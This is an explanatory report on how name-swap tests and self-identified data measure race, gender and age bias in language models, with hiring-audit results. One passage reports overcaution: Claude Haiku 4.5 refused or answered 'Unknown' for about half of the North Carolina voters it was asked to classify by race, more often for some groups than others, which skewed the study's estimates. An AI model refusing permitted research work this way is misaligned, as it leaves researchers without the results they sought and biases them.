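# Name-swap tests and data from self-identified people as measures of bias in language models

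## What are the two kinds of measurement, and what does each one estimate?

Companies and public bodies use language models to read what people write, such as job applications, student essays, and questions about health or money. This report calls a model biased when its output depends on the writer's race, gender or age in a way it should not. Researchers look for this bias in two main ways. In a name-swap test, they change only the name in a text and compare the model's outputs. The other method uses self-identified data, which is text from real people who have stated their own race, gender or age. Researchers run these texts through the model unchanged and compare the results by group.

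*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) includes a small name-swap test. It replaces "She" in "She decided to work as" with male names, giving "Luca decided to work as" and "Eren decided to work as". The model completes each version, and the analyst compares the occupations and their probabilities with those for female wording. A sentence written for a test with a slot for the name is called a template. Because everything outside the slot stays the same, a systematic difference between the completions has to come from the word in the slot.

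The other method uses data from people who identified their own race. In an invented example, a school district has 600 essays by students who ticked a box for their race on an enrollment form. A model grades the essays from 1 to 6, and Black students average 3.4 and White students 3.8. The essays are unaltered, and these are the grades the students would actually get. But the cause of the 0.4-point difference is unknown. It could be the names at the top of the page, dialect, the topics students chose, or the effects of weaker teaching, which a fair human grader would also have marked down.

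Name-swap tests estimate a name effect, the change in output that the name alone causes. Data from self-identified people estimate an observed gap, the difference in average outcome between real groups. The two estimates often differ because the observed gap can have causes other than the name.

### From employers to language models

Economists developed name-swap tests before language models existed, because ordinary data could not settle whether employers discriminate. A survey may show that Black workers earn less than White workers with the same schooling, but the gap might reflect something that employers saw in applicants and the survey did not record. Some researchers responded with audit studies, sending matched pairs of people, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same job in person. But two people are never identical, however carefully researchers match their height,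 clothes and manner. The applicants also know what the study is about, and paying them is expensive.

Written applications avoid most of this. British researchers had been sending them to employers since at least 1970, in studies that became known as correspondence experiments, though some early ones did not fully match the applicants' skills. In the best-known American version, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan took real resumes from two job sites, removed the names and contact details, and altered them enough that they no longer described the original owners. They used Boston resumes as templates for Chicago and vice versa, replacing schools and employers to fit. From Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, they chose first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people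 in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people did not read as expected. Maurice and Jerome, for example, were distinctively Black names in the birth records, but many respondents did not see them that way.

For most job ads, the researchers sent two stronger and two weaker resumes, and randomly gave one resume in each pair a Black-sounding name. They sent 4,870 resumes in response to more than 1,300 ads. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The study estimated that a White-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience.

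Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they assigned names, not race, and that the average Black American may not have such a distinctive name. Some employers may also have missed the name or not read it as a sign of race. The study measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages. These limits carried over when other researchers applied the design to language models.

The name-swap test reached language models by at least two routes. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) describe language researchers borrowing directly from social scientists' audit studies. Pelossi and colleagues trace another route from software engineering through CheckList, a method in which Ribeiro and colleagues replaced single items in a test sentence, such as a name or a place, to expose failures in language software. In 2023, Veldanda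 and colleagues closely adapted the title of the 2004 study to ask whether Emily and Greg were still more employable in the era of ChatGPT.

The design gets stronger in one respect when the subject is a model. An employer who has read a resume under one name cannot read it afresh under another, so the economists had to randomize names across thousands of resumes and compare averages. A model can read the same resume under every name on the list, with no memory of the last reading. The tester gets both outcomes for the same document. (Many models choose their words partly at random, so the tester still has to repeat each run or use many documents.)

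### Real text is one choice, real identity another

In a name-swap test, the tester assigns the identity, while in self-identified data, the person has stated it. Whether the text is synthetic or real is a separate choice, so a tester can, for example, swap names in real text. People often confuse the two distinctions and think of name-swap tests as artificial and self-identified data as realistic.

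Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, assigned identities to real text. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that had both a resume and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, pronouns and titles. They also replaced each applicant's college with one drawn at random from three large Texas universities, because a historically Black college or a women's college would have indicated the applicant's actual race or gender, and removed mentions of a husband or wife. They kept the applicant's own answers about classroom experience.

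Tonneau and colleagues include the opposite mixture, in which the testers write the question but the identity comes from a real person. They put fixed questions to chatbots, including one from a user with two days of unexplained weight loss who asks whether to see a doctor. Each version of a question comes with a different cue, the information that indicates the user's group. In one version, a note in the chatbot's memory gives the user's name as Tyrone. The mixture appears in another version, where the question follows a conversation from a dataset of real chats. In that conversation, a user recorded as a Black man had asked about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power, and the only cue to his identity is what he wrote.

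| | The tester assigns the identity | The person stated the identity |
|---|---|---|
| **Text written for the test** | Names put into a template, as in Pelossi and colleagues; a fixed question with a user name in memory, as in Tonneau and colleagues | A fixed question placed after a real person's earlier conversation, as in Tonneau and colleagues |
| **Real text** | Real applications with swapped names, as in Gaebler and colleagues | Unaltered essays or applications, compared by the writers' stated group |

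The 2004 resumes fall between the two rows because they began as real documents and the researchers then rewrote parts of them. A comparison by Gaebler and colleagues nearly fits in the bottom right. Before swapping any names, they compared the model's ratings of the unaltered applications by race and gender. The applicants had not reported either, so the researchers assigned both by watching the interview videos. Groups inferred this way can be wrong in ways that a person's own statement is not.

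The row shows what kind of text a result applies to, so a finding on one-line templates may not carry over to a ten-page application. The column shows what the tester is comparing. Swapping names on real resumes makes the test more realistic, but it still estimates a name effect rather than an observed gap.

The test in the top right cell measures the effect of a person's history on the answer to a standard question, which is neither a name effect nor the gap in everyday use. If the medical advice changes, the cause could be the earlier conversation's topic, its spelling and grammar, or the chatbot's own previous replies. Because the final question is the same for everyone, the test also leaves out differences in what people from each group would have asked.

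### Splitting the gap in two

A little algebra connects the two main quantities. Let X be a text, for example a job application with the name left blank, and let n_a and n_b be names typical of groups a and b. Let f(X, n) be the model's output for text X under name n. If the model accepts or rejects, f is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and its average is a selection rate. Write E_a for an average over the texts that people in group a wrote, and E_b for an average over group b's texts. The observed gap is then

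observed gap = E_a f(X, n_a) − E_b f(X, n_b)

Now add and subtract one more quantity, E_a f(X, n_b), which is the average output for group a's texts under group b's names:

observed gap = [E_a f(X, n_a) − E_a f(X, n_b)] + [E_a f(X, n_b) − E_b f(X, n_b)]

Only the names change in the first bracket, so it gives the name effect. The second bracket keeps the names fixed and changes the texts, which gives the content effect, the part of the gap that comes from differences in what the groups write. The added term cancels, so the equation holds for any model and any two groups.

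The equation does need the added term, however, which ordinary records never contain because no applicant from group a applied under a name from group b. The auditor has to produce that number by swapping names on real texts from group a and running the model again. This name-swap test gives the first bracket, and self-identified data gives the gap on the left. Subtracting the first bracket from the gap gives the content effect. A name-swap test on templates gives the first bracket only if the model reacts to names in templates as it does in group a's real texts.

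Two invented cases show how far apart the numbers can be. Both concern a model that shortlists job applicants.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group a's texts, a's names | 46% | 55% |
| Group a's texts, b's names | 48% | 52% |
| Group b's texts, b's names | 55% | 55% |
| Name effect | −2 points | +3 points |
| Content effect | −7 points | −3 points |
| Observed gap | −9 points | 0 points |

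In case 1, a name-swap test alone shows a small disadvantage of 2 points for group a, while a comparison of outcomes alone shows a disadvantage of 9. Both measurements are correct. Most of the 9-point gap comes from the content of the applications, but these figures can't be used to tell whether the model is picking up real differences in qualifications or penalizing a style of writing. Whether a content effect counts as bias is a separate question.

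The model in Case 2 would pass an audit of outcomes because it selects 55% of each group. But it adds 3 points for a name from group a, which offsets the 3 points group a loses because of the text of its applications. If next year's applicants from group a wrote applications just like group b's, a gap of about 3 points would appear even though the model hadn't changed.

The split depends on which group's texts the auditor uses for the name swap. The equation above measures the name effect on group a's texts, but an auditor could instead swap names on group b's. Suppose that in case 1 the model shortlists 51% of group b's texts under group a's names. The name effect on those texts is then 51 − 55 = −4 points, the content effect is 46 − 51 = −5, and the total is still −9. The two splits differ because the model reacts to names more strongly in some texts than in others.

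Employers in the 2004 experiment may have done the same. On weaker resumes, the callback rate was 8.50% for White-sounding names and 6.19% for Black-sounding names, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. On stronger resumes, the rates were 10.79% and 6.70%, a gap of 4.1 points. The evidence that the gap widened is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the increase in callbacks that stronger resumes brought to White-sounding names narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Still, an auditor has good reason to report which texts produced a name effect, and to test both sets where possible.

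The equation also requires everyone in group a to have a name typical of group a. Many people do not, and a name is only a rough guide to the group a person identifies with, so the split is approximate when the data contain people's actual names.

### Ratios and error rates

Auditors of hiring tools usually report the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of a comparison group, usually the group with the highest rate. The ratio is 0.84 (46 divided by 55) in case 1 and 1 in case 2.

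The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces US job discrimination law, issued these guidelines with other federal agencies. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally take a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Case 1 would pass because its ratio is at least 0.8.

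The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. Under the same paragraph of the EEOC guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 9-point gap in case 1 is about four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The gap could count as adverse impact if it is also practically significant, even though the ratio of 0.84 is above four-fifths. With 50 applicants in each group, the same gap is smaller than its standard error.

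A ratio can give a different impression from a difference in points, because a small difference produces a low ratio when few people are selected. The callback rates in the 2004 experiment, 6.45% and 9.65%, were only 3.2 points apart, but their ratio is 0.67, well under four-fifths. The 9-point gap in case 1 gives a higher ratio, 0.84. The guidelines concern real applicants, so applying their benchmark to invented ones is only an arithmetic comparison. If a model gives scores, the ratio can also depend on which score counts as selection. Gaebler and colleagues therefore calculated the ratios for their 1-to-5 ratings at three different cut-offs.

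When a task has a right answer, an auditor can compare a model's error rates across groups. Suppose a model has to detect anger in messages whose writers have said what they felt. It misses the anger in 20% of the angry messages from group A and 12% of those from group B, an error-rate gap of 8 percentage points. The share of messages the model labels angry would be a poor substitute, because one group may have written more angry messages. False alarms need a separate comparison, because a model can miss anger more often in one group and wrongly report it more often in the other.

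The split into names and content also applies to errors, with f set to 1 when the model makes a mistake and 0 when it does not. Swapping the name on a message does not change what the writer felt, so if the label flips from angry to calm, one of the two labels must be wrong, even if the auditor doesn't know which. A content effect on errors means the model labels one group's writing less accurately than the other's, even under the same names.

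All of this assumes that the answer key is correct. If human graders marked one group's essays too harshly, a model that copies their grades will show no error-rate gap. Often there is no answer key. Tonneau and colleagues had none for their medical, legal and salary questions, so they could test whether the advice changed with the cue but not whether it was correct. For the medical questions, a physician's review had at least limited the set to symptoms where the advice should not depend on the patient's demographic group.

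### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Writers on audits often use two concepts from US employment law that roughly match the two measurements. Disparate treatment means that an employer treats someone worse because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A disparate treatment claim depends on the employer's motive.

A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but burdens one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. An employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless the challenger shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

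In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the leading case on disparate impact, an employer required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. A name-swap test would have found no gap, because changing an applicant's name would not change whether they met the requirements. The whole gap was a content effect, produced by differences in applicants' schooling and test scores.

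A name effect therefore looks more like evidence of disparate treatment, while an observed gap looks more like the first step in a disparate-impact claim. These legal categories fit only loosely, because a model has no motive in the ordinary sense and an observed gap includes any name effect along with all its other causes.

The legal standing of disparate impact is in dispute. Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated June 9, calls the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional and argues that unequal effects should lead to liability only where they point to likely intentional discrimination. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* said the opinion changes neither the statute nor the regulations, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The EEOC has been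 moving to withdraw its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive portions from January 2027, without affecting how other agencies apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The adverse impact ratio remains a usable statistic whatever happens to the guidelines, but the 0.8 threshold has no other basis.

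## How well does a name stand for the group a person identifies with?

Many people don't have a name typical of their group. How much this matters depends on what the researcher uses the name for. In a name-swap test, the name is a treatment, and it works if the employer or model reading it takes it as a sign of the group. Researchers also use names to label people by group in real records that don't state race or gender, and the label is right if the person belongs to that group.

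A name can be a good treatment, meaning that readers associate it with a group, without being a good label for the group its bearers identify with, and vice versa. The 2004 resume experiment left out Maurice and Jerome because many people did not read them as Black. They were poor treatments but would have been reasonable labels. Several correspondence experiments have used Keisha to signal a Black applicant, but it is a doubtful label. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that only 56% of the Keishas in New York State birth records had Black mothers.

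### Where the name lists come from

Researchers choose or classify names using lists that give the share of each name's bearers in each group. One source for these lists is birth records. Gaddis used records of all New York births from 1994 to 2012, which give the mother's race and, separately, her education. Birth records miss everyone born abroad, about 13% of the US population according to *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018).

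Tzioumis used mortgage applications to measure the racial and ethnic makeup of first names, because US lenders have to collect applicants' race and ethnicity. Three sets of applications from 2007 and 2010 contained 2.66 million first names. After dropping most names with fewer than 30 entries, Tzioumis published the racial and ethnic shares for 4,250 names. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) lists far more, with 136,000 first names from the voter files of six Southern states that ask voters for their race. However, it covers only registered voters, who must be adult citizens.

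These lists describe who has a name, which is the information needed when a name is used to label a person's group. When a name is used as a treatment, the tester needs to know how people read it. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names, and ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. Human ratings are only a starting point for a test on a model, because how often a model such as Llama infers race from a name has to be measured on that model.

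The lists can disagree about a name even when parents everywhere choose names in the same way, because the populations differ. Only 4.2% of the people in the mortgage data are Black, against about 22% in the voter files. If a name is ten times as common among Black people as among everyone else, the odds that a bearer in the voter files is Black are 10 × 22/78, or 2.8 to 1, a probability of 74%. In the mortgage data, the odds are 10 × 4.2/95.8, or 0.44 to 1, a probability of 30%. Rosenman and colleagues found that the mortgage list gives considerably lower probabilities of being Black. They suspect that its probabilities are too low for the whole country and that those in their own list, from the voter files, may be slightly too high.

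### What a 90% threshold leaves out

Testers usually want names that clearly belong to one group, so they set a minimum share of a name's bearers who must be in that group. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) considered a name from North Carolina's voter records only if at least 90% of its bearers were in the intended group. They then used five names for each group.

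Few Black Americans have a first name that would meet a 90% threshold. In Gaddis's New York records, only 18.9% of Black children had a first name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did, so the threshold would exclude at least 81% of Black children. It would also exclude those named Jamal (80%) or Latoya (84%). Black mothers used only 15 names more than 3,000 times, and most of these were also common among White mothers, such as Anthony, Ashley, Joshua and Kayla. Isaiah was the only one of the 15 that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. The pattern is similar among adults. When Tzioumis checked the mortgage list against 20,000 other applicants, most Black applicants had a first name whose bearers were less than 20% Black.

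Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, found too few distinctively Black names when they chose names for three surveys. They required at least 90% of a name's bearers to belong to the group for White, Hispanic and Asian first names, but had to lower this to 80% for Black first names and 45% for Black surnames. Only nine of the 1,000 most common US surnames have a majority of Black bearers.

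Other groups drop out for different reasons:

- **Non-binary people.** Weeber and colleagues found no names that stand for them. They used names without a clear gender and called the group "unisex", since an ambiguous name does not make its bearer non-binary.
- **Immigrants.** Birth records omit people born abroad and voter files omit non-citizens. The minimum counts on the lists also remove rare names, which many immigrants have.
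- **American Indian and multiracial people.** Kozlowski and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, excluded both groups because names were too weak a guide to them.

A name-swap test that uses a handful of distinctively Black names can accurately measure the effect of those names, but it gives little information about how the model treats a Black applicant called Joshua.

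### What else a distinctive name conveys

The names that pass may also differ from other names in ways besides race. In New York, 91.8% of children named DaQuan and 92.1% of those named Jabari had Black mothers, so the two names indicate the mother's race about equally well. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

Gaddis surveyed 7,881 people online in 2014 and 2015. Each person saw 20 of 200 first names, sometimes with a surname, and gave the race they associated with each. They were less likely to see a name as Black if more educated Black mothers tended to choose it, as with Jalen and Nia, than if less educated Black mothers did, as with DaShawn and Tanisha. Testers who choose the names most reliably read as Black are therefore choosing names from less educated families. If they use names like Jalen instead,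 a result of no difference might mean only that readers missed the racial cue. Of the 89 name-based correspondence experiments Gaddis found, only 17.5% had pretested how people perceived the names, while 37.5% had reused names from the 2004 experiment or from one other published list.

Crabtree and colleagues asked about class directly, in five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 combinations of first and last names. In three of the surveys, people guessed the education and income of someone with a given name. Their guesses were highest for White and Asian names, lower for Black names and lowest for Hispanic names. In the fourth, people guessed only the person's social class, and they again ranked Black and Hispanic names below White ones. In the fifth, 1,858 people read that a named person had a high school degree, a state school bachelor's degree or an Ivy League bachelor's degree.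 They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names and the same degree. The Ivy League degree reduced the difference considerably but did not remove it.

Bertrand and Mullainathan, however, found little sign that employers inferred social class from the names on the resumes in their study. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (Butler and Homola, 2017) also defends using such names, and Crabtree and colleagues cite it as evidence that signals of class do not influence the people in these experiments. Crabtree and colleagues also acknowledge that their own surveys prompted people to think about class, while employers reading resumes get no such prompt. People can clearly infer class from a name when asked, but it is less certain whether they act on it unprompted.

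If models react as people do, the problem should be worse in short templates than in full applications. A resume lists degrees and jobs that show the applicant's background, but in a one-line template the name is the only clue to it.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a flaw for a name to signal class. If racial discrimination partly consists of assuming that Black people are poor, matching names on perceived class would remove part of what the test is supposed to find. Crabtree and colleagues present both this view and the opposite one, that names are a poor proxy for race alone, and endorse neither in general. They advise researchers to decide which effect they want to measure and pretest the names accordingly. Under either view, a lower score for DaQuan is a real effect of the name, but an auditor can't be sure that Jabari would get a lower score too.

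There is less evidence on whether names signal foreignness. Three of the surveys also asked about citizenship, but the article analyzes only perceptions of education, income and class. Names probably still signal foreignness, since first names partly reflect how far a family wants to assimilate, as Tzioumis notes. A Vietnamese American called Emily adds to the count for Emily, while one called Thanh has a name that can pass the threshold. If a model answers differently for Thanh, the cause may be presumed immigration or language, and the test can't separate these from race.

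People also infer age from names. Johfre tested 228 American names in a study for *Sociological Science* and found that people were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White than as Black. The ages people guessed were also a poor match for the bearers' average birth years, so researchers cannot use birth records to tell which names sound equally old.

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that tying names to gender and race in language research raises problems of validity and ethics, including harm to individuals and to how groups are represented. Three of its four authors are trans and write that common inference methods probably cannot interpret their names. The ethical objection is strongest when software uses names to label real people, because it puts them in categories they did not choose. A name-swap test on invented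 applicants does not directly misgender anyone, but its results can still leave out everyone whose name does not fit any list.

### How often names give the wrong label

*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared labels inferred from names with people's own answers about their gender and race. The researchers emailed a survey to about 140,000 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 took it. They ran the respondents' published names through four tools that infer gender and four that infer race.

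The most popular tool for inferring gender from names, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but its error rate varied widely between groups. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and it was wrong for 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was also wrong for 57% of transgender people and for every non-binary person, since it can only return male or female. Part of the problem with Chinese names is that writing them in Latin letters removes information about gender. The masculine name 张伟 and the feminine name 张薇 both become "Zhang Wei", so extra training data would not recover the difference.

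Race was harder to infer from names. The best tool was wrong for 14% of people, even though Lockhart and colleagues counted partly correct answers as correct. It mislabeled fewer than 10% of White, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean authors, but between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African authors. Errors also varied with their parents' education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian authors, so an auditor can't correct the labels with a single error rate for each race.

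A common precaution is to keep only the labels a tool assigns with high confidence. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three gender tools, found that this reduces errors among the people who remain but disproportionately excludes people from Asian countries.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Wrong labels usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a researcher sorts people into two pools by name. A share p of the people in pool A belong to the group of interest, and a share q in pool B. Suppose also that the outcome depends on group alone, so that members average m and everyone else averages n, whatever their names. The average in pool A is then pm + (1 − p)n, and in pool B it is qm + (1 − q)n. Subtracting one from the other gives

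measured gap = (p − q)(m − n)

The measured gap equals the true gap, m − n, multiplied by p − q. If 80% of pool A (p) and 10% of pool B (q) belong to the group, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. Statisticians call this reduction attenuation. A researcher who knows p and q can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by p − q, which is 0.7 in this example.

The formula also applies when names are the treatment, with p and q as the shares of readings in which the model associates each name with the group. If the model doesn't make that association in some readings, a name-swap test understates the group's effect on its output. Gaebler and colleagues included a check for this in their teacher-hiring study.

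All this assumes that the outcome is unrelated to the name among people of the same group. The New York birth records suggest otherwise, at least for outcomes that depend on parents' education. If group members trail non-members by a points in pool A and by b points in pool B, the measured gap is pa − qb. The table keeps the true average gap at 5 points. It assumes that a fifth of the group has distinctive names, which is close to the New York figure, and that group members in pool B are typical of the other four-fifths.

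| Members with distinctive names trail by | Other members trail by | Measured gap | After dividing by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 8 points | 4.25 points | 6.0 points | 8.5 points |
| 3 points | 5.5 points | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |

If people with distinctive names are worse off than the rest of their group, the measured gap can exceed the true one, and the usual correction then increases the error. If they are better off, the measured gap shrinks by more than the formula predicts, so the correction is too small.

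### Language models as name classifiers

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured this distortion on real outcomes in *Who Gets Counted?*. They used ten tools, three of them language models, to label the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names and, in some cases, their addresses. The voters had stated their own race, and the voter file also records party and age, so the researchers could compare each gap calculated from the labels with the true one.

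In the sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. The gaps measured with the tools' labels were all 36% to 65% too small, ranging from about 18 to 34 points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 looked more accurate than the other language models only when the people it left out weren't counted. Among voters who had stated one of the four main categories, it was right for 89.3% of those it labeled, but it labeled only half. For the rest, it refused, answered "Unknown" or occasionally gave a category outside the four. Pyethnicity, an older kind of tool trained on voter files, labeled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time. When the researchers kept only pyethnicity's most confident labels, matching the number Haiku had given, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

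Haiku also left some groups unlabeled more often than others, giving no label to 75% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Counting its labels would put the Black share of the sample at 9.7%, when the true share was 25%. Among Black voters, it answered "Unknown" mostly for older people, so those it did label were unusually young. This made the gap in average age between White and Black voters appear to be 10.3 years instead of 4.3. Most of that error would have remained even if every label Haiku gave had been correct. Adding the voter's county to the request cut the share Haiku labeled from 53.8% to 31.1%, even though county makes race easier to guess.

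A statistical method called BIRDiE estimated the gap in Democratic registration at 54.1 points, much closer to the true figure. It starts from probabilities of race based on surname and address, then estimates race and the outcome together instead of assigning each person to one group. The method assumes that the outcome is unrelated to surname among people of the same race in the same area. In a limited check, Pipal and colleagues found no sign that this assumption failed. Their results cover one state and two outcomes, so an auditor would still need a sample with stated race to know whether the method works elsewhere. Even if it does, a law on bias audits might not accept inferred groups.

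### What self-identification fixes

Asking people how they identify removes the error of guessing from their names. A Black student called Joshua is recorded as Black, and a non-binary applicant can say so if the form allows it. The answers still depend on the categories the form offers. Lockhart and colleagues offered US census categories to authors around the world. When asked about race, 2.9% gave no answer and 5.9% wrote in their own description, and the researchers left both groups out of the analysis of race.

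Two official sources can also classify the same community differently. Rosenman and colleagues found that the census often puts people with surnames associated with the Lumbee tribe of North Carolina, such as Locklear and Oxendine, in a residual group that includes American Indians, while the voter files list most of them as White or Black. The company that supplied the files had also merged the questions on race and ethnicity, so anyone who reported being both Black and Hispanic appears only as Hispanic.

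Many people don't report the group they identify with. The survey of authors had a response rate of 14%, and race is missing for 9.3% of voters in Georgia's voter file and 0.5% in Alabama's. Missing answers bias a comparison if the people who withhold them differ from the rest of their group, and there are signs that they can. Among the 628 authors who reported a race but not a gender, the best tool for predicting race was wrong for 51%, compared with 14% overall.

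Even a complete and accurate answer records how people see themselves. Others may see them differently, and discrimination can depend on how others see them. Lockhart and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the suspected mechanism. In their example, a study asks whether journals treat authors with East Asian names worse than authors with British names. The name is the right measure there because the suspected bias is a reaction to the name. Self-identified data are suited to measuring how a model's results affect the members of a group. If a model gives lower grades to essays with Black-sounding names, a Black student called Ashley may not be marked down, but her grade still belongs in the average for Black students.

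## What do name-swap tests find in current models, and how stable are the results?

Recent name-swap tests mostly find small average effects, and their direction often depends on the model and the task. The test prompts range from one-line templates to real requests that people sent to a chatbot.

### Choosing a name for a sentence

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is going to a 20th high school reunion", and asked which of two first names fit better. They wrote 30 sentences and drew the names at random from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Five small open-weight models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, gave 300,000 answers.

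The order of the two names had the largest effect. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Gender had the second-largest effect. Moving a typically male name from first place to second raised the odds that the model would choose the other name by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Race had the smallest effect, changing the odds by a factor of 1.5 at most. Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that models prefer White names, but two of the five models showed a slight preference in the opposite direction. The researchers shuffled the order of the names, so the preference for the first one should not favor any group on average.

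It is unclear how much of this is bias. Someone going to a 20th reunion was probably born in the 1980s, so picking the older-sounding name is reasonable. Other choices look more like stereotypes, such as Mistral 7B's leaning toward female-sounding names for a person who had fought with a spouse. But a forced choice between two names makes a model use whatever associations it has, and hiring software doesn't have to choose a name for an applicant.

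### Callbacks for invented applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested how 14 models respond to names in job applications. They followed the design of an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The names came from lists used in earlier experiments on employers. Each model read one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

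| Result | Models, with the gap in callback rates in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Favored White names | GPT-3.5-turbo (2.12) |
| Favored Black names | Llama-3.1-8B (3.01), GLM-5.1 (1.60), DeepSeek-V3.1 (1.04), Qwen3.5-397B (1.04), Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.70), Gemma-4-31B (0.67), GPT-4o-mini (0.61) |
| Favored Black names, but not significantly after correction for testing 14 models | Grok-4.1-fast (0.40), Gemini-2.5-flash (0.37) |
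| No significant gap | Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-oss-120b, Claude 3 Haiku |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, was the only model in the test released before 2024 and the only one that favored White names. Its gap was about as large as the gap among human employers, which Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) put at 2.1 points in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. Gao and colleagues put the human gap in the same experiment at 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation.

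Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models with results for gender, ten favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one model represents the older generation. Other results from 2023 also don't fit the pattern. Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable race or gender gap, and researchers at Anthropic led by Alex Tamkin found a model that favored women and minorities. The finding that none of the 13 later models significantly favored White names is firmer.

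The name also changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer much more often than its average gap of 3 points suggests. The model gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The gap implies that the Black-named candidate won in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White-named candidate in about 1,460, so most of the differences cancel out in the average.

### Other questions about the same person

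A model that favors Black names for callbacks may not favor them on other questions. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put 200 first names into 211 short biographies and had 19 models answer 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 labeled people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But 18 labeled them self-disciplined less often, by an average of 6 points, and 18 labeled them aggressive more often, by about 1 point.

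Most of these gaps were too small to be significant in any one model. Only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The main evidence is that the models agree on the direction of the gaps, but this is weaker evidence than it looks if the models learned from much of the same text.

Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected when they trained models to avoid the kind of bias that auditors most often check for. The study did not examine the training, but a second experiment, which used dialect as the cue, fits this explanation. When the same content was written in African American Vernacular English instead of Standard American English, all 19 models called the writer hireable less often, by 31 points on average. If Törnberg is right, models are least likely to show a penalty for Black applicants in tests that compare callbacks by name.

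Salary estimates showed a different gender pattern from most of the callback tests. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized resumes, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, using hundreds of different full names for each group. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

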